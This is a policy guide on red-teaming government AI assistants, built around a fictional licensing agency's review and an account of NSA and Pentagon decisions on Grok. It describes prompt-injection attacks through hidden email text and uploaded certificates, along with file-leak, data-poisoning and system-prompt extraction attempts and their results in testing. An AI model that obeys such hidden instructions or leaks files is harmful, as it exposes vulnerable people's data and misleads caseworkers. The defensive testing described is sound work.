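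Queues are harder to avoid, because a shared team of six testers could do only about 40 exercises a year of the size the licensing agency needs. If 100 agencies asked at once, the last would wait more than two years. The team should start with systems that can do serious harm and that strangers can reach. If it tested systems in the order agencies asked, a staff chatbot that drafts meeting notes might come before an assistant that can reveal home addresses. The team could give agencies with lower-risk systems a checklist and a set of automated attacks, then test the systems with worrying results.

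The most serious objection to central testing is that the testers have different priorities from the agencies they serve. USAi's safety evaluation tests for hate speech, NSA tests for hacking ability, and FedRAMP assesses cloud services. These are reasonable priorities, but none would lead a tester to ask what someone's former partner could learn by emailing a licensing office. More money for central testing would not solve this alone, because testers would still have to learn about that threat from someone who knows the agency's work.

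Small agencies can at least show central teams which needs they share. If 30 licensing boards reported the same three threats to GSA or their state governments, a central team could write a test they could all use. A request from one board would probably get low priority. This is also a good reason for small agencies to write threat tables before they can afford testers, since a central team can do little with a general request to check whether an assistant is safe.

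## Reusing another body's tests: a worked case

A threat table also helps a small agency judge another body's test results. Suppose a board that licenses plumbers uses the same contractor's assistant as the licensing agency, and the board's testers tried 400 times to extract another person's file without success. The licensing agency would like to accept that result and do less testing itself.

The licensing agency could use a bad result more easily than a clean one. If the plumbers' testers had extracted a file by hiding white text in an email, the agency could send its own assistant the same email the next morning to see whether the attack worked. A clean result is evidence about a second system only if the two systems are alike in every way that could let an attack through.

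### Conditions for reuse

Before relying on a clean result, an agency should check the model version, the safeguards and settings, the users and data, the threat model, and the amount of detail in the report.

Companies often sell several versions of a model under one name, so a report may describe a version the agency never uses. The mismatch is easy to miss because an assistant looks the same on screen after its contractor switches versions. The agency should ask for the exact version identifier and compare it with the one in the report.

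A model's settings can matter as much as its version. FedScoop reported that Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. A test report written before that change could have been accurate at the time but useless for predicting the chatbot's later behavior. A contractor who makes minor edits to an assistant's instructions can cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

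Users and data differ between bodies more than they seem to. A ministry may have tested its assistant on typed forms from its own staff, while the licensing agency receives photographs of certificates from strangers. In a photograph, an attacker can hide text that would not fit into a form with fixed fields.

Two reports can also use the same heading for different threats. Under "data leakage", one team might test whether a model repeats its training data, while another tests whether the assistant reveals a file it found in a search. Only the second test addresses the threat to someone hiding from a former partner.

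Finally, the report needs to state how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, what access they had and what they counted as a success. Often no such report is available, since even the large agencies GAO examined were not collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

Few reports will pass all five checks, but a report that fails some can still be useful. If only the model version differs, the agency can rerun a sample of the old attacks, perhaps 50 out of 500, to see whether they still fail. If the agency's assistant has wider permissions than the one in the report, rerunning the attacks helps much less, because the original testers had no reason to look for files that their assistant could not reach.

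### What carries over and what does not

Tests of hosting security are the most reusable, since a cloud provider uses the same buildings, encryption and backups for many customers. Federal agencies must by default accept FedRAMP assessments for systems at or below the impact level assessed, according to Federal News Network's *OMB’s new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points*.

FedRAMP does not accept risk on an agency's behalf, and its certification classes reflect how much a provider discloses and reports, not how secure the service is. Rules in force since July 2026 also require each agency to review the provider's configuration guide and choose the relevant security settings (FedRAMP, 2026).

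A model's general behaviour carries over in part from one agency to another. If two agencies use the same version of a model, it will probably refuse similar requests and be vulnerable to similar tricks at both, except where an agency's own instructions and filters change its behaviour.

Local documents, permissions, connected tools and staff habits do not carry over. For example, the plumbers' assistant can open only the file of the person who wrote in, and its testers made 400 attempts to get past that restriction. The licensing agency's assistant does not have that restriction. The plumbers' board's caseworkers may also read 15 drafts a day carefully, while the licensing agency's staff hurry through 60.

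### NSA's review of Grok and the Pentagon's decisions

NSA's classified review of several large language models in November 2024 deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. People familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal that other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, did not raise the security concerns that NSA found with Grok. The Pentagon as a whole later adopted Grok anyway.

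| Date | Decision on Grok |
|---|---|
| Under President Biden | The Pentagon's AI office declines to pursue any use |
| July 2025 | The same office awards xAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees to allow Grok in classified systems |
| August 2026 | The Pentagon adds Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform for staff |

The AI office declined for its own reasons. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, xAI made it hard to trace the model's training data, the guardrails were weak, and the company had not red-teamed its technology enough. The office later contracted with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon's AI ethics and safety team kept circulating memos about Grok's problems. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, left in early 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

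These decisions do not necessarily contradict one another. By August 2026 the review was 21 months old, and xAI had released new versions of the model. The uses also differed. Officials reportedly found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, but good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A war game with invented data can tolerate weaknesses that would be dangerous in an assistant that reads letters from the public.

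Some of the reasons had little to do with testing. When the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems, Claude was the only model available in them, and the department might soon need to replace it because of a dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused.

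The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced that it had accredited Grok for Government at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. This announcement is also easy to misread as a test result, but the department uses these levels to check cloud services that host data, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The accreditation is good evidence about where data is stored but poor evidence about whether a poisoned document can mislead the model. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that an organisation that approves a platform for sensitive data still has to settle permissions, the choice of model for each task and human review.

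Relying on another body's negative verdict can also be a mistake. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. The label followed a dispute over contract terms, though an agency might have taken it for a security finding, and in August a federal judge called the designation "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent.

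Outsiders cannot tell how much weight NSA's review deserved in any of these decisions, because they cannot check any of the five conditions. They do not know which settings NSA used, which attackers it considered or whether xAI has since fixed the problems. An official with a clearance can read more, but may be unable to explain her reasons in an unclassified file or tell the vendor what to fix.

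An unclassified summary that listed the version, the settings, the type of threat and the status of fixes would give other agencies most of what they need without revealing how to carry out an attack. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for an account, unclassified as far as practicable, of the concerns that NSA and GSA had raised about Grok, how the Pentagon had dealt with each, and any testing of its own (Warren, 2026).

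The amount of evidence that agencies cannot read will probably grow. NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House order that gives NSA its new testing role provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the agencies that will use the models. Even developers may not learn the results (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has also stopped publishing its findings, so a small civilian agency has to get most of its evidence from vendors, GSA and similar bodies.

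### An illustrative review: inherited evidence and questions

The licensing agency and all its figures are fictional. Suppose it is a US federal body, so FedRAMP's rules apply, and it has the 32 working days it planned for the review, or 240 hours at 7.5 hours a day. The agency starts with three pieces of evidence from elsewhere.

| Evidence | How well it fits | What the agency does with it |
|---|---|---|
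| FedRAMP package for the cloud service | Same service, but each customer chooses its own settings | Accepts the hosting security and checks its own settings |
| A central team's test of the model | Same family, earlier version, no uploaded documents | Reruns a sample of the attacks |
| The plumbers' red-team report | Same version and contractor, narrower permissions | Ignores the clean result on file leaks and copies two successful hidden instructions |

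Reading this evidence and questioning the contractor takes 10 of the 22.5 hours the agency set aside for scope and rules, and saves only a few hours of attack testing. The agency benefits more from the cloud assessment, which it could not have done itself with 40 staff.

The agency sends the contractor six questions:

- Which exact version of the model does the assistant use, and can you change it without telling us?
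- How do its instructions and filters differ from those at the plumbers' board?
- Which files and systems can the assistant's account open?
- Which findings from your own testing have you not fixed?
- Which of your suppliers can see our files?
- What do your logs record, and can we read them ourselves?

The agency can ask these questions freely because the contractor's assistant has no FedRAMP certification of its own. If a service is certified, an agency may still ask general questions about the certification data, but FedRAMP forbids it from requiring extra material unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency that wants a red-team report from the provider of a certified chatbot should therefore write down why it needs one.

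The contractor replies that it can switch models at any time and that the assistant's account can open every case file. The contract therefore needs a term covering model changes, and the testers should focus on the account's access to case files.

### Tests, hours and a decision rule

The plan gives the attacks 75 hours. At about eight minutes per attempt, including notes, the agency divides them like this:

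| Threat | Test | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of another person's file | 150 emails that try to extract one | 20 |
| Hidden instructions in an application | 120 uploaded certificates | 16 |
| Stolen password or curious employee | Check access rights, and whether the logs show misuse | 9 |
| False document in the files | 60 attempts to plant an invented rule | 8 |
| False advice | 60 old emails with known correct answers | 8 |
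| Biased treatment | 30 pairs of applications that differ only in where the applicant trained | 8 |
| Exceeding instructions | Requests for records that do not exist | 4 |
| Known attacks on the model | An automated sample from the central team's test | 2 |

The agency assigns no attack hours to the threat of a compromised supplier, because it cannot test its suppliers' networks. It relies instead on the contractor's answers, the contract and the cloud assessment.

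The director writes her decision rule before the attacks begin, so that a launch date cannot influence it. It has three parts:

- If a harm cannot be undone, such as a leaked address, one success stops the launch until the contractor removes the cause. After a clean test, the evidence must also support an expectation of less than one leak in ten years.
- If a caseworker could catch the harm, a success means that the assistant launches only with a limit that makes the harm less likely.
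- If there is no attacker, the assistant must not do clearly worse than the caseworkers' own past replies.

### What 150 clean attempts are worth

The testers send their 150 emails and extract nothing. By the formula for a test with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/150, or 2%.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how many attacks the agency expects. It receives 6,000 emails a year and guesses that 1% of them, or 60, might try to get somebody else's file. If 2% of those succeeded, there would be 1.2 leaks a year, about 12 times as many as the director's rule allows. A former partner who kept trying would have an even chance of success after 35 emails.

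The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. The bound also applies only to deliberate attacks. The assistant could confuse two electricians with the same name when nobody is attacking it. If it leaked a file in response to 2% of all 6,000 emails, it would leak 120 times a year.

The agency would need about 1,800 attempts without a success to meet the director's rule by testing alone. The remaining 1,650 would take 220 hours, nearly as long as the entire review. Automated attacks would cost less, but many would be nearly the same, and 1,800 similar emails are weaker evidence than the formula implies. If even one attempt succeeded, the agency would also have to go back to the contractor with most of its money spent.

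### Narrowing the permissions instead

The contractor estimates that it can rebuild the search in 40 hours. In the new design, an ordinary program looks up the sender's registered email address and finds the matching case number. It then gives the assistant only the file for that case and the published rules. After a caseworker approves the draft, the program sends the reply to the registered address, whatever return address the message contains. The assistant never receives anyone else's file, so no wording in a message can make it reveal one.

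Testers can check this much more directly. In six hours, they use the assistant's account to request 50 other case files, confirm that the system refuses every time, and read the rule that produces the refusals. Including the rebuilding, the agency spends 46 hours, about a fifth of the time the extra attempts would have taken, and gets better protection.

The change still leaves ways to obtain an address. Someone who can change the registered email address can still receive the replies, so caseworkers have to confirm any new email address by telephone. Files can also contain other people's details. Staff spend eight hours looking through a sample and find a training company's letter that lists the home addresses of ten apprentices, with a copy in each apprentice's file. The contractor removes the list from what the assistant can read, and the agency searches the remaining files for similar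 letters before launch.

The caseworkers also lose the assistant's search for similar past cases, though they can still search for these themselves under their own logins.

Reducing the assistant's permissions also limits the harm hidden instructions can do. Three of the 120 uploaded certificates produced a draft recommending approval. The director stops the assistant from recommending decisions instead of having the contractor try to improve the filter. The assistant now lists which documents an application contains, and the caseworker opens each certificate before she decides. The testers use the last 16 of the 30 hours reserved for retesting to repeat the 120 uploads. Two of the uploads get the assistant to list a missing certificate, which the caseworker will discover when she tries to open it.

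On the old emails, the assistant gives two wrong answers and the caseworkers' original replies contain three. Sixty emails are too few to show which is better, but the assistant is not clearly worse. In the paired applications, however, the assistant asks for extra evidence from four applicants who trained abroad and from only one who trained at home. That could be chance, but unfair demands for evidence could keep someone out of work for months. The director therefore keeps foreign certificates away from the assistant until the contractor has found the cause and the testers have tried many more pairs.

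The other tests reveal nothing that would stop the launch. The director authorises the assistant for 12 months, on condition that these limits stay in place and a caseworker reads every draft.

### When to test again

The authorization lists the events that make the old results unreliable and what the agency will repeat after each.

| Trigger | How the agency finds out | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
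| New model version | The contract requires 14 days' notice | Saved attacks, advice and paired applications |
| New instructions, filters or search | The same contract term | Saved attacks and tests of the changed part |
| New permission or tool, such as sending replies without a caseworker | The director has to approve it | The threat table and a full exercise |
| New kinds of users or documents | The agency's own plans | Tests with realistic examples of them |
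| Major change to the cloud service | The provider's notices and quarterly reports | Settings and access rights |
| An incident or a new attack, here or at the plumbers' board | Logs, the contractor and the other board | That attack and variations on it |
| Careless reading of drafts | A supervisor plants a few errors each month and removes any that staff miss | Hidden-instruction and advice tests, with caseworkers reading the drafts |
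| Twelve months without a full exercise | The authorization expires | All 75 hours of attacks |

The quarterly reports are a recent FedRAMP requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a provider must list major changes, vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, and any incidents. Somebody at the agency has to read the reports, and because they arrive every three months, a change may already be weeks old when the agency learns of it. In an emergency, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lets a provider make a change before sending the notice.

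The agency therefore also runs a small set of saved attacks every month. One asks the assistant to reveal its contractor's instructions, which succeeds about three times in four and does little harm. If 20 attempts at this attack in a row fail, the contractor has almost certainly changed something, and the agency should find out what before it relies on its old results.
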